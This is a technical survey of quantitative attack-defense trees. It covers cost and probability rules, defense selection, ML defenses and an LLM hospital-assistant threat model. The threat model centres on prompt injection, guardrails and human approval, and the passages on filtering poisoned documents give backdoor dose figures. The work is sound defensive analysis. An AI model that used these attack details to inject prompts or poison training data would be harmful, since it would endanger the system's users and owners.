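*Foundations of attack-defense trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2010) gave the formal definitions. Every node belongs to either the attacker or the defender. Children belonging to the same player break the node's goal into steps under an OR or an AND. A node may also have one child belonging to the other player, which is its countermeasure. The same rules apply to the countermeasure. Defenses can appear at any level of the tree, whereas some earlier notations allowed them only at the leaves.

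Kordy and colleagues use the example of an attack on a server:

- Attack the server (OR)
  - Insider attack (AND)
    - Connect to the internal network
    - Get a colleague's login details
  - Steal the server
  - Attack from outside
    - Countermeasure: firewall

In the yes-or-no case, a countered attack succeeds if "attack and not defense" is true. If every attack step and the firewall work, the outside attack fails, but the attacker still reaches the root through the insider attack or the theft.

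If an attack has probability *x* of succeeding on its own and a countermeasure has probability *y* of stopping it, the attack succeeds with probability *x*(1 − *y*). Kordy and colleagues give all five basic actions a probability of 0.4. The outside attack then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the insider attack 0.16 and the theft 0.4. If the actions are independent, the total success probability is 1 − 0.76 × 0.84 × 0.6 = 0.617.

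If the attacker can disable the defense with probability *z*, applying the same rule twice gives a success probability of *x*(1 − *y*(1 − *z*)). An attacker who can switch off the firewall half the time raises the outside attack's success probability from 0.24 to 0.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.32.

The attacker's minimum cost is calculated differently at the defender's nodes. If the defender has several alternative defenses under an OR, the attacker must defeat all of them, so the costs of defeating them add up. If a defense needs several parts under an AND, the attacker only has to defeat the part that costs least to defeat. A defense that the attacker cannot defeat has an infinite cost, so the firewall in the server example rules out the outside attack. The insider's two steps cost €100 and €200, and the theft costs €400, so the minimum cost is €300.

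Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) proved in *Attack—Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that an attack-defense tree is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns and exactly one wins. Either can be converted into the other without changing the winner. The proof concerns whether an attack succeeds, not how often.

*ADTool* (Kordy, Kordy and colleagues, 2013) describes a free program that draws these trees and evaluates them from the bottom up, even when they have several thousand nodes. The program gives nodes with the same label the same value, which keeps the inputs consistent but does not prevent it from counting shared leaves more than once.

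### Defender's costs against attacker's costs

A defender with a limited budget must choose which countermeasures to buy. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, by Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, models this choice in two stages. The defender picks a set of defenses, then the attacker sees them and picks the cheapest attack that still works.

In one of the paper's small examples, the attacker can choose between an attack that costs 5 and one that costs 10. The defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8.

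| Defenses bought | Defender's cost | Cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Against the cheaper attack | 4 | 10 |
| Against the more expensive attack | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | None |

The third option is dominated, because the defender pays 8 and the attacker's cost does not rise. The other three form the Pareto front.

The bottom-up procedure gives each defense leaf two (defender's cost, attacker's cost) pairs, which are (0, 0) if the defender does not buy the defense and (its price, ∞) if the defender does. At every node, the analyst adds the defender's costs, combines the attacker's costs by the rules above, and discards dominated pairs. For trees with shared nodes, the method uses a binary decision diagram that places all the defenses before all the attacks, because the attacker reacts to the defender's choices. In the worst case, every combination of defenses is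 on the Pareto front, so *n* defenses can produce 2^*n* entries.

Copae and colleagues also analyzed a published tree for stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. One step, phishing, can reveal both the victim's username and password. They first counted phishing as two separate actions and then as one shared action:

| Phishing counted as | Pareto front (defender's cost, attacker's cost) |
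|---|---|
| Two actions | (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165) |
| One shared action | (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140) |

An earlier analysis gave only the last attacker's cost on each front, 165 or 140, which assumes a defender with unlimited money. The full fronts also show how badly double counting can mislead a defender. On the first front, the best purchase for a budget of 30 is a cover for the cash machine's keypad, which seems to raise the attacker's cost from 90 to 150. But if one phishing attack yields both username and password, the cover alone doesn't help, because the attacker can go through online banking for 80.

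In this framework an active defense disables its node completely, and the paper leaves to future work any defense that sometimes fails. The framework can still represent a defense that only raises the attacker's costs. Suppose the query attack on the shop's image filter takes 1,000 queries, and the shop limits each trade account to 100. The attacker now needs ten accounts instead of one, which raises the cost of the attack from $210 to $300. If the analyst modeled the limit as disabling the attack, the recorded cost would be infinite. To get $300, the analyst can add an attacker's step that counters the limit, "open nine more accounts", at a cost of $90.

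### What *y* has to mean

With probabilities, it is harder to repair the model by adding a step. Let *x* be the chance that an attack succeeds without the defense and *x*′ the chance that it succeeds with the defense in place. For *x*(1 − *y*) to equal *x*′, *y* must be

*y* = 1 − *x*′/*x*

If the defense never helps an attack, this is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defense stops. It can differ from the share of all attacks that the defense detects, because a detector may mostly catch attacks that would have failed anyway.

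An analyst who has measured *x*′ can put it straight on the leaf and doesn't need *y*. The formula saves work only if a value of *y* from elsewhere also holds for this attack.

The formula suits random checks by a person. Suppose an employee looks at a random 30 percent of the pictures that the shop's filter accepts and always recognizes banned goods. The check does not depend on how the attacker altered the picture, so *y* is 0.3 for every method of attack. The value of the query attack's leaf drops from 0.5 to 0.35, and no one has to rerun the attack to calculate this.

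The analyst still has to decide where to attach the defense. The seller uploads a picture of a knife up to 60 times, with a 5 percent chance of acceptance each time. If the employee deletes a banned picture but lets the seller continue, the check applies to each upload. The chance per upload falls to 0.035, but the chance over 60 uploads falls only from 0.95 to 0.88. If the employee also closes the account, the check applies to the whole campaign, because the campaign ends at the first accepted picture, whether or not the employee catches it. The chance over 60 uploads is then 0.954 × 0.7 = 0.67.

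### Four machine learning defenses

The numbers in the following examples are illustrations unless the text names a source.

#### Query limits

A query limit moves the attacker to a lower point on the curve of success against budget. How many attacks it stops depends on what the attacker needs. Take the invented figures for copying the shop's filter, and suppose that a limit cuts the attacker from 100,000 queries to 10,000:

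| Fidelity needed | Success with 100,000 queries | Success with 10,000 queries | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The same limit stops a ninth of the attacks at the lowest threshold and all of them at the highest. If the attacker can use ten accounts, *y* is 0 in every row. The analyst should therefore take the leaf's value from the curve at the budget the limit allows, and include the price of extra accounts.

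#### Data filtering

Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of poisoned documents. This could mean that it detects nine out of ten attacks and removes every document in those attacks. In that case *y* is 0.9, and the formula works at any dose.

It could also mean that the filter removes about nine out of ten documents from every attack. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100. An attacker who places 250 documents would be left with about 25 and fail, while one who places 2,500 would be left with about 250 and could succeed. A value of *y* = 0.9 would be wrong for both attacks, since the filter stops the smaller one completely and the larger one hardly at all.

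The filter may still be a good defense. An attacker who relies on web comments would have to post ten times as many, about 1.9 million, which is more than Graf and colleagues considered feasible. The tree should show this as a higher cost for placing the data.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training produces a new model, so the old model's attack success rates do not apply to it. In Yamaguchi and Aoki's experiment on clothing images, adversarial training weakened most surrogate attacks but raised the contribution of query attacks by about half. For the query attacks, *y* would be about −0.5, so it cannot be the probability that the defense works.

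A defense can also affect attacks in other trees. Khaled and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist evasion were easier to copy. A single countermeasure under "find an alteration that fools the model" would therefore leave out the defense's effect on copying. The analyst has to run each attack against the retrained model and replace all the affected values.

#### Certified robustness

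For some models, researchers can prove that altering a particular input by up to a stated amount will not change the model's answer. This proof is called a certificate, and a model usually has certificates for only some of its inputs.

Suppose that an attack fools the shop's old filter on 50 of 100 test pictures. The shop replaces it with a filter that correctly classifies 60 of the pictures with a certificate. The formula with *y* = 0.6 gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. In fact the certificates guarantee only that the attack succeeds on at most 40 pictures. It might succeed on all 40 of the others or on none, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40. If an experiment finds that the attack fools the new filter on 30 of those 40, the analyst can split the leaf into two steps under an AND:

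- The attacker's picture has no certificate: 0.4
- The attack works on a picture without a certificate: 0.75

Together these values give a success rate of 0.30. An attacker who can choose among pictures will pick one without a certificate, which raises the first value to nearly 1 and the success rate to about 0.75. A colored border may also exceed the size that the certificate covers.

### Choosing among defenses that change rates

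The Pareto analysis can still help if the analyst evaluates the tree separately for each set of defenses. Suppose the shop considers three:

- A data check for $800 lowers the chance of inserting doctored pictures from 0.6 to 0.2.
- A random check of accepted pictures for $1,000 stops 30 percent of successes on every route.
- Adversarial training for $1,500 lowers transfer from a surrogate from 0.4 to 0.1 but raises the query attack from 0.5 to 0.6.

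The next table gives the probability of the likeliest attack for each combination.

| Defenses | Defender's cost | Likeliest attack | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Poisoning | 0.378 |
| Data check | $800 | Queries | 0.250 |
| Random check | $1,000 | Poisoning | 0.265 |
| Adversarial training | $1,500 | Poisoning | 0.378 |
| Data check and random check | $1,800 | Queries | 0.175 |
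| Data check and adversarial training | $2,300 | Queries | 0.300 |
| Random check and adversarial training | $2,500 | Poisoning | 0.265 |
| All three | $3,300 | Queries | 0.210 |

The undominated choices are no defense, the data check alone, and the data check with the random check. None of them includes adversarial training, because at these values it strengthens the attack that becomes most likely once the shop checks its data.

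An extra defense can help the attacker here, whereas in a tree where every defense switches something off, the worst it can do is waste money. Each added defense also doubles the number of combinations, and each combination may need its own experiment. In practice the shop would measure only the few it had the resources to run.

### Attackers who adapt

Defenses tested only on fixed attacks tend to do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so a value of *y* from such a test is best treated as an upper limit. For example, if *x* = 0.5 and a detector catches 90 percent of the altered pictures that an existing program produces, the leaf's value falls to 0.05. If the attacker then changes the program to avoid the detector, and the detector catches only 30 percent of the new pictures, the value rises to 0.35.

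The analyst can represent adaptation as the attacker's counter to the defense. Let *z* be the chance that the attacker gets a picture past the detector that it would otherwise catch. With *y* = 0.9 and *z* = 2/3, *x*(1 − *y*(1 − *z*)) also gives 0.35. This makes the assumption about adaptation explicit and lets the analyst assign a cost to adapting. The analyst still has to measure *z* in tests where the attacker knows about the defense.

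The attacker in Copae and colleagues' model reacts to the defenses too, but only by choosing among attacks already in the tree. If an attacker invents a new alteration, the tree needs a new leaf. A certificate's limit holds for every method, including those not in the tree, as long as the alteration stays within the stated size.

### A hospital assistant built on a language model

Nagaraja and Bahsi's two 2026 studies cover the same hypothetical system, in which patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator program plans the work, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators, and sends a prompt to a large language model. The attacker may want to interfere with medical procedures, obtain health records, or stop staff and patients from accessing them.

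#### Likelihood times impact

In the study that uses likelihood and impact ratings, Nagaraja and Bahsi give detailed results for the first goal. They multiply each risk's likelihood by its impact, which they also rate from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorized procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
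| One patient's information affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection is the most plausible path to the two outcomes with the highest scores. The paper rates its likelihood 4 because an attacker needs no medical knowledge and only ordinary access. If the hospital strengthened the prompt interface, the paper notes, another path could become the most plausible. Poor separation of user sessions, another route to misdiagnosis, has a likelihood of 3 to 4. These ratings imply that blocking prompt injection completely would reduce the misdiagnosis score from 20 to 15 at best.

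The products also depend on how the analyst numbers the scale. A risk with likelihood 4 and impact 4 scores 16, and one with likelihood 3 and impact 5 scores 15. If each impact level stood for twice as much harm as the level below, and the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 to match, the scores would be 32 and 48, and the order would reverse.

#### Exploitability scores

The other study replaces the likelihood ratings with exploitability scores from CVSS. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose CVSS because security teams already use it and public databases contain scores for many real vulnerabilities. CVSS also divides difficulty into separate factors, such as the privileges an attacker needs, and a defense can change one factor at a time. Simpler ratings such as DREAD are easier to apply but seldom refer to known vulnerabilities. Nagaraja and Bahsi argue that any numbers for a system still at the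 design stage would be vague without a large shared source of data.

An OR takes the highest score among its children and an AND takes the lowest, because a high score means an easy step. An ordered AND also takes the lowest, after an adjustment to the last step. To inject a prompt, the attacker first needs a way into the channel that carries prompts to the model. The tree has five:

| Way in | Score | Defense | Score with defense |
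|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's device | 3.89 | Tie sessions to approved devices | 1.62 |
| Hijack a user's login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Act as a malicious user | 2.84 | Narrower permissions | 1.23 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption checks | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Keys with limited permissions | 0.90 |

Without defenses, the OR node scores 3.89, the value for hijacking a device. Four of the five ways in have low complexity, so the injection step is also rated low-complexity and scores 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two stage scores, so it is also 3.89, the highest the formula allows.

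Impact enters the calculation only at the root, so a step that serves several goals has the same exploitability in each. For interference with medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi assume a high impact on the integrity of information and none on confidentiality or availability, which CVSS converts to 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10, in the "high" category.

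#### What the defenses achieve

They then compare four sets of defenses for this path. The cost levels run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) and cover engineering, equipment, operation and inconvenience to users.

| Defenses | Ways in | Injection | Path | Overall | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
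| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The guardrails rewrite prompts into a standard form, keep instructions separate from data, and block attempts to override the system's instructions. High-impact medical actions require human approval.

The results are similar for attacks on the orchestrator. Protecting all the ways in lowers the path's value to 1.62, as does protecting the orchestrator's operation. Doing both also gives 1.62.

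The cost level for a set of defenses is not the total of their separate costs. Protecting all five ways in is rated 2–3, although it includes device protection, which is rated 3 by itself. A hospital that read the table as a price list would think the larger package cost no more than device protection alone. The Pareto analysis of Copae and colleagues adds up the defender's costs, so it would need amounts of money or hours of work instead of these levels.

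### Testing the scoring rules

Multi-factor login alone lowers the score for hijacking a login from 2.84 to 1.23. The OR node stays at 3.89 because hijacking a device is still easier. That score is right for an attacker who can do either and needs only the easier one, but it doesn't account for attackers who can try both. Suppose hijacking a login works with probability 0.3 and hijacking a device with probability 0.4, independently. An attacker who tries both gets in with probability 0.58. If stronger login cuts the first probability to 0.05, the total falls to 0.43, while the probability of the more likely attack stays at 0.4.

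The same rule applies higher in the tree. Mismanaged sessions, orchestration errors and model tampering are three other routes to interfering with medical procedures, and each also scores 3.89. Even if the hospital blocked prompt injection entirely, the goal's score would stay at 7.5.

When an AND node takes the lowest score among its children, human approval appears useless once the hospital has protected the ways in. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this an advantage because it keeps a hospital from paying twice for the same reduction, though they still recommend approval as a safeguard. Multiplying probabilities would show the benefit of adding approval. If the attacker gets in with probability 0.3 and the injection then works with probability 0.3, the attack succeeds with probability 0.09. A reviewer who stops 80 percent of the remaining attacks lowers this to 0.018.

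Long attacks raise the same problem, because a chain of ten steps that each score 3.89 also scores 3.89. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.9, all ten succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The scores can also rank attacks in the wrong order. A single step that scores 2.84 and works 60 percent of the time would be more likely to succeed than the chain, despite its lower score.

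These rules treat exploitability like minimum skill, where only the hardest step counts and shared leaves don't distort the result. They mislead an analyst who reads the result as a likelihood, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do.

The majority rule for the complexity of the injection step breaks this pattern, because a defense can lower the score without affecting the attacker's best route. If the hospital made hijacking a login and stealing an access key more complex but left devices unprotected, three of the five ways in would have high complexity. The path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22, although hijacking a device would be as easy as before. The rule makes sense only if the way in affects how hard the injection is, and in that case the analyst should score each combination separately.

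#### Scores that hardly differ

Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5 overall before any defenses. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that most of the attacks are possible over a network, are not complex, and need no special privileges or help from a user. They also give each goal the same level of impact. They advise readers to look at the structure of the trees and at how much each defense lowers a score, and not to treat equal scores as equal risks.

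They acknowledge that CVSS version 3.1 has no good way to represent some attacks on language models, such as flooding a model with prompts that take a lot of computation or trapping its tools in endless loops. They suggest moving to version 4.0, which describes the conditions for an attack in more detail. Finer categories would separate more of the branches, but the success rates would still be missing.

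The two guardrails, rewriting prompts and separating instructions from data, each raise the complexity of the injection step from low to high, which lowers its score from 3.89 to 2.22. Using both also gives 2.22. By this measure, the hospital should buy only the separation of instructions from data, because it has the lowest cost level, whether it stops 10 percent of injections or 99 percent. To choose between the options, the hospital would have to measure how often the same attacks succeed against each guardrail and against both together.

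Alerts, logging and prompt monitoring do not change the scores, because they do not make a single successful attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi count them as separate benefits that help the hospital respond and limit the harm. But monitoring can also lower the chance of success for an attack that usually takes many tries. If each injected prompt independently has a 5 percent chance of working, an attacker who can send 60 prompts has a 95 percent chance of success. If monitoring leads the hospital to block the account after five prompts, the chance falls to 23 percent.

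## How far the numbers can be trusted

The 5 percent chance for each injected prompt has to come from a test or someone's judgment, and either can be wrong. The figure at the root can also be wrong if the analyst left out a branch or the system has changed since the test.

### Too few trials

Suppose the hospital tries 50 injected prompts and none of them works. If the true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, all 50 fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. This drops below 5 percent only when *p* exceeds about 0.058, so at 95 percent confidence the test rules out only success rates above about 5.8 percent. At a rate of 5.8 percent, an attacker with 60 tries would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

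As a rule of thumb, ruling out attack success rates above *p* takes about 3/*p* attempts, all unsuccessful, or 300 for 1 percent and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. Yamaguchi and Aoki recorded success rates of zero for surrogate attacks after adversarial training, but each zero comes from 50 images.

The upper limit of 0.058 is easy to use in an AND node, where it is multiplied by the probability of the other step. If the attacker must also hijack a login, which works with probability 0.3, the probability that both steps succeed is between 0 and 0.3 × 0.058 = 0.017.

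The analyst should calculate the upper limit for an OR from the trials themselves instead of combining the limits of its leaves. Suppose the hospital tests ten kinds of injection with 50 prompts each, and all 500 prompts fail. Putting the upper limit of 0.058 on each leaf gives 1 − 0.942¹⁰ = 0.45 for the OR. But if all ten rates were that high, at least one of the 500 prompts would almost certainly have worked. If the leaves are independent, the chance that all 500 fail is (1 − *P*)⁵⁰, where *P* is the value of the OR, so the upper limit for the OR is also 0.058.

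These limits allow only for chance. They don't help if the hospital's test prompts are weaker than an attacker's.

### Numbers from expert judgment

When there are no measurements, analysts estimate the leaf values by judgment. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) argues that describing a step more precisely does not make it easier to estimate in practice, although many people assume it does. For example, most companies can get figures for card skimming at cash machines, but few can get them for skimming with one particular audio technique.

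The method lets the analyst enter whatever is known at any node, then searches for values that fit the whole tree. Suppose penetration testers find that a two-step route works 6 percent of the time, and the analyst is sure that the first step works at least half the time. The second step must then work between 6 and 12 percent of the time once the first has succeeded. If the entries contradict each other, the method can find a smallest set of conflicting entries for the analyst to check.

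Experts often prefer words to numbers, and someone then has to translate the words. *strideSEA* (2025), a security evaluation method, converts "low", "moderate" and "high" likelihood into 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Bitton and colleagues use 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 for vulnerabilities of high, medium and low complexity. The choice can decide which of two routes looks more dangerous:

| Route | With 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | With 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 |
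|---|---|---|
| One hard step | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Three medium steps | 0.125 | 0.23 |

Bitton and colleagues provide some evidence on how far experts agree. They asked eight experts in security and attacks on machine learning to compare features of attacks in pairs. One question was whether it is harder for an attacker to manipulate a sensor's data or to get data resembling the model's training data, and by how much. The experts had to revise inconsistent answers. For example, someone who rates A twice as hard as B, and B three times as hard as C, should rate A about six times as hard as C.

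The experts' agreement was 0.75 on Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With eight experts, this means an average correlation of about 0.71 between two experts' rankings. But *W* compares only the order of the estimates and ignores their size. If one expert gives three leaves probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, and another gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, *W* is 1, yet their estimates for an AND node, which multiplies the three probabilities, differ by a factor of 1,000.

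### Missing branches

Leaving out a branch under an OR makes the system look safer than it is. Without the poisoning branch, the shop tree gives a minimum cost of $210 instead of $100 and a total success probability of 0.33 instead of 0.583. If the shop blocked every fake trade account, the shortened tree would show no remaining risk, but poisoning would still succeed with probability 0.378. Leaving out a step under an AND makes the attack look easier than it is.

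A tree can only contain attacks that someone thought of. *The Influence of Architectural Styles on Security* (2014) recommends a team of experts for this reason, and because most of the values are educated guesses. If two analysts work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose one finds 12 attacks, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second analyst found two thirds of the first one's attacks, so the second list of 10 is probably about two thirds of the total. That suggests a total of 15, and the two analysts have found 14 between them. The true total is probably higher, since both are likely to miss the same obscure attacks.

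Software can widen the search for attacks. *SynAT* (2026) presents a program that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts rejected 19 of its 121 trees, 13 because Huawei's security knowledge base already covered the attack. They accepted the other 102, which suggests that the knowledge base lacked many publicly discussed attacks. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that generates trees from a program's source code. It produced 240 attack steps using 89 techniques, but there was no comparable system to check it against, and the count does not measure how many steps it missed.

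### Old measurements

*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) warns that historical data are of limited use because security changes quickly. Machine learning models can change even faster. In an example from Bitton and colleagues, the owner retrains the model every hour.

The age of a measurement matters more when the leaf describes a stored picture than when it describes the method that produced the picture. Suppose an altered picture fools the shop's current filter with probability 0.5, and each hourly update has a 10 percent chance of ending its effect. After a day, the picture still works with probability 0.5 × 0.9²⁴, or about 0.04. But an attacker who runs the query attack again on the latest version may still succeed half the time.

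A major new version can change the method's rate too. An analyst who applied Gray Swan's prompt injection rate for Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would overstate the danger almost threefold. Changes to a model can also make an attack stronger, as adversarial training did for one of the query attacks on the clothing classifier. An analyst should record the model version and test date with each measured value, and repeat the test after a major update.

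### Which leaf could change the decision

No analyst can measure every leaf well, but not every error affects the decision. A sensitivity analysis changes one leaf at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. For example, suppose an attacker has two ways to get a banned picture into the shop:

- Get the picture into the shop (OR)
  - Fool the filter (AND)
    - Open a trade account: 0.5
    - Query attack: 0.04
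  - Break into a staff computer and approve the picture: 0.03

The shop can afford one defense. Query monitoring would halve the success rate of the query attack, and stronger staff logins would stop the break-in completely. The table shows the total success probability with each defense if one leaf's probability is wrong by a factor of ten, or by less where a factor of ten would push it above 1.

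| Change to the tree | With query monitoring | With stronger logins | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.020 | Logins |
| Account: 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.002 | Logins |
| Account: 1 | 0.049 | 0.040 | Logins |
| Query attack: 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.002 | Logins |
| Query attack: 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.200 | Monitoring |
| Break-in: 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.020 | Monitoring |
| Break-in: 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.020 | Logins |

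The value for the account cannot change the decision by itself, so the shop does not need to spend money on measuring it. The decision would change if the query attack were much easier than the analyst thought, or the break-in much harder.

The analyst can also calculate that monitoring becomes the better choice once the query attack's probability exceeds about 0.117. If the estimate of 0.04 came from 2 successes in 50 trials, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.005 to 0.137, which includes 0.117, so the test does not show which defense is better. With 8 successes in 200 trials, the interval would end at 0.077, and the shop could choose the logins unless the break-in estimate is badly wrong.

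Changing one leaf's value at a time can miss the combined effect of errors in several leaves. Doubling either the account's value or the query attack's value still leaves the logins as the better choice, but doubling both makes monitoring better.

### Intervals and fuzzy values

The analyst can also give each leaf a range of values and calculate the resulting range at the root. For most attributes, including cost and probability, this takes two bottom-up calculations on a proper tree, one using the lowest values and one using the highest. If a query attack costs between $150 and $400, a surrogate attack costs $320, and each also requires a $10 account, the minimum cost is between $160 and $330.

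The analyst should compare defenses at the same leaf values, because their ranges can overlap even when one defense is always better. Suppose an attack's success rate is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and one defense stops 50 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed while another stops 60 percent. The remaining success rates are 0.05 to 0.45 and 0.04 to 0.36. These ranges overlap, but the second defense is better whatever the attack's true success rate is.

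A fuzzy value adds detail to a range by giving each number in it a degree of possibility from 0 to 1. Dang and colleagues show how to combine such values. Suppose one step takes 3 days (possibility 1) or 2 days (0.4), and the next takes 5 days (1) or 6 days (0.6). Each combination gets the lower of its two degrees, and a total that several combinations produce gets the highest of theirs. The two steps take 7 days with possibility 0.4, 8 days with possibility 1 and 9 days with possibility 0.6. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

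Dang and colleagues prove that the bottom-up procedure works with fuzzy values on proper trees, though the order of calculation matters. In their example, a bank robber can sneak in, which takes no time, or break in, which takes 5 minutes. Opening the vault then takes either 50 or 60 minutes, so the fastest attack also takes 50 or 60 minutes. But if the analyst adds up the time for each attack before picking the faster one, 55 minutes also appears as a possible answer. It comes from comparing 60 + 0 with 50 + 5, which wrongly assumes that the same vault could take 60 minutes on one route and 50 on the other.

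For the same reason, the distributive law fails for fuzzy values, so the existing decision-diagram method cannot handle trees with shared leaves. Dang and colleagues left that problem open. Someone also has to choose the degrees of possibility, so fuzzy values show how an expert's doubts affect the result but do not make the expert's estimate more accurate.

### Generated attack paths

Bitton and colleagues used their expert comparisons to score the severity of attacks on machine learning, based on the access and knowledge an attacker needs and the attack's complexity, impact and success rate. The experts gave the most weight to the attacker's access and knowledge, and considered the deployed model's file the hardest to reach. Attacks that need only queries or similar data therefore received the highest scores. Poisoning scored low, despite its impact, because the attacker needs write access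 to the training data.

The extension to MulVAL uses these scores in a wider analysis. The user describes the network as a list of facts, such as which machines can connect to each other and where the owner stores the training data. Rules state what each attack requires, and the program works out every path to the attacker's goal. The demonstration network has a public web server, a prediction service and a database of training data, and the program found two ways to make the model misjudge an input:

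| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack on the prediction service | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Break into the web server, tamper with the database, poison the model | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the owner should deal with the query attack first. That ranking depends heavily on the value of 0.35 for poisoning, which stands for a low success rate. The printed formula assigns 0.71 to a low success rate and 0.35 to a high one, probably by mistake. If poisoning is given 0.71 instead, both paths have a risk of 0.20, so a factor-of-two error in one leaf is enough to remove the difference between them.

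This approach can find combinations of steps that an analyst might overlook, and the user can rerun it whenever a firewall rule changes. An attack tree is easier to draw before the system exists, and it can show steps that no network scan would find, such as bribing an employee. It can also include a measured success rate for the owner's model. Bitton and colleagues use only three likelihoods for vulnerabilities and treat every other condition as certain.

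### Scores from published attacks

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai designed *FRAME* for system owners who do not specialize in attacks on machine learning. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system, one kind of attacker and the harm that different attacks would do. The program then scores each attack on a fixed list in four steps:

1. Multiply the scores for the conditions that the attack needs, such as access to the training data, and rescale the result to a feasibility between 0 and 1.
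2. Multiply the feasibility by the success rate of similar attacks in published research.
3. Do this separately for digital and physical versions of the attack, and combine the two likelihoods as in an OR.
4. Multiply by the impact and by 10.

If a digital attack has a feasibility of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.6, its likelihood is 0.48. If the physical version has a likelihood of 0.1, the two combine to 1 − 0.52 × 0.9 = 0.53. With an impact of 0.9, the attack scores 4.8 out of 10.

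The score is useful only for comparing attacks on the same system. The first step rescales feasibility on a logarithmic scale, setting the most feasible attack on the list to 1 and the least feasible to 0, so if the owner made every attack ten times less feasible, the scores would hardly change.

Shapira and colleagues tested the program on six real systems, including an e-mail malware filter, a program that ranks product reviews and a controller for satellite beams. People who worked on each system filled in the questionnaire, then reviewed the five highest-ranked attacks and agreed with the rankings. Three specialists also discussed each system and rated the results together, giving an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy.

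This is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The specialists saw the results before judging them, which may have influenced their opinions, and they gave joint ratings, so it is unclear how much they agreed at first. Nobody attacked the six systems. Having each specialist rank the attacks separately before seeing the program's ranking would be a stronger test. The specialists also suggested asking how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may detect an attacker who sends many.

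*FRAME*'s method of updating a score after adversarial training is also doubtful. It multiplies the old score by the attack's success rate against retrained models, so a score of 6.0 and a rate of 30 percent give 1.8. But the old score already includes the earlier success rate. For a purely digital attack that used to succeed 60 percent of the time, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3/0.6 = 3.0. The demonstration leaves the model extraction score unchanged, although Khaled and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist evasion were easier to copy.

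*FRAME* offers a ready-made list of attacks with estimated success rates, so using it takes less work than building an attack tree. A language model extracted the rates from research papers, and the average accuracy score in a manual check of 50 records was 0.8. An attack tree can show how an attacker could combine a break-in with poisoning, or how blocking trade accounts would stop several attacks at once. *FRAME* cannot show either because it scores each attack separately.

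### Can non-specialists use the trees?

Managers, lawyers and medical staff may know things about a system that its engineers do not, so it matters whether they can read and draw the trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, studied 102 students at Leiden University. Fifty-three were computer science students with about three years of programming experience. The other 49 were mostly students of law, governance or policy and had about two and a half months of programming experience.

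Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture. They could then take a quiz on existing trees and had four weeks to draw three trees at home: one from a set of components, one from a written description and one for a scenario of their own.

The groups performed similarly on most tasks. Of 89 trees drawn from the description, 57 matched the original in their numbers of nodes, branch types and levels, and the share was almost the same in each group. Both groups found the trees useful for communication. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that a limited technical background is enough.

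Some of the quiz results are less encouraging:

| Topic of the questions | Computer science students, correct | Other students, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf nodes | 70% | 40% |
| Attack vectors | 45% | 34% |
| Levels of abstraction | 37% | 26% |

Only the difference on leaf nodes was statistically significant, but it matters for calculations because the numbers go on the leaves. The low scores on the other two topics suggest that neither group fully understood the trees after one lecture. The researchers also judged only 58 of the 87 trees for the students' own scenarios to be largely complete.

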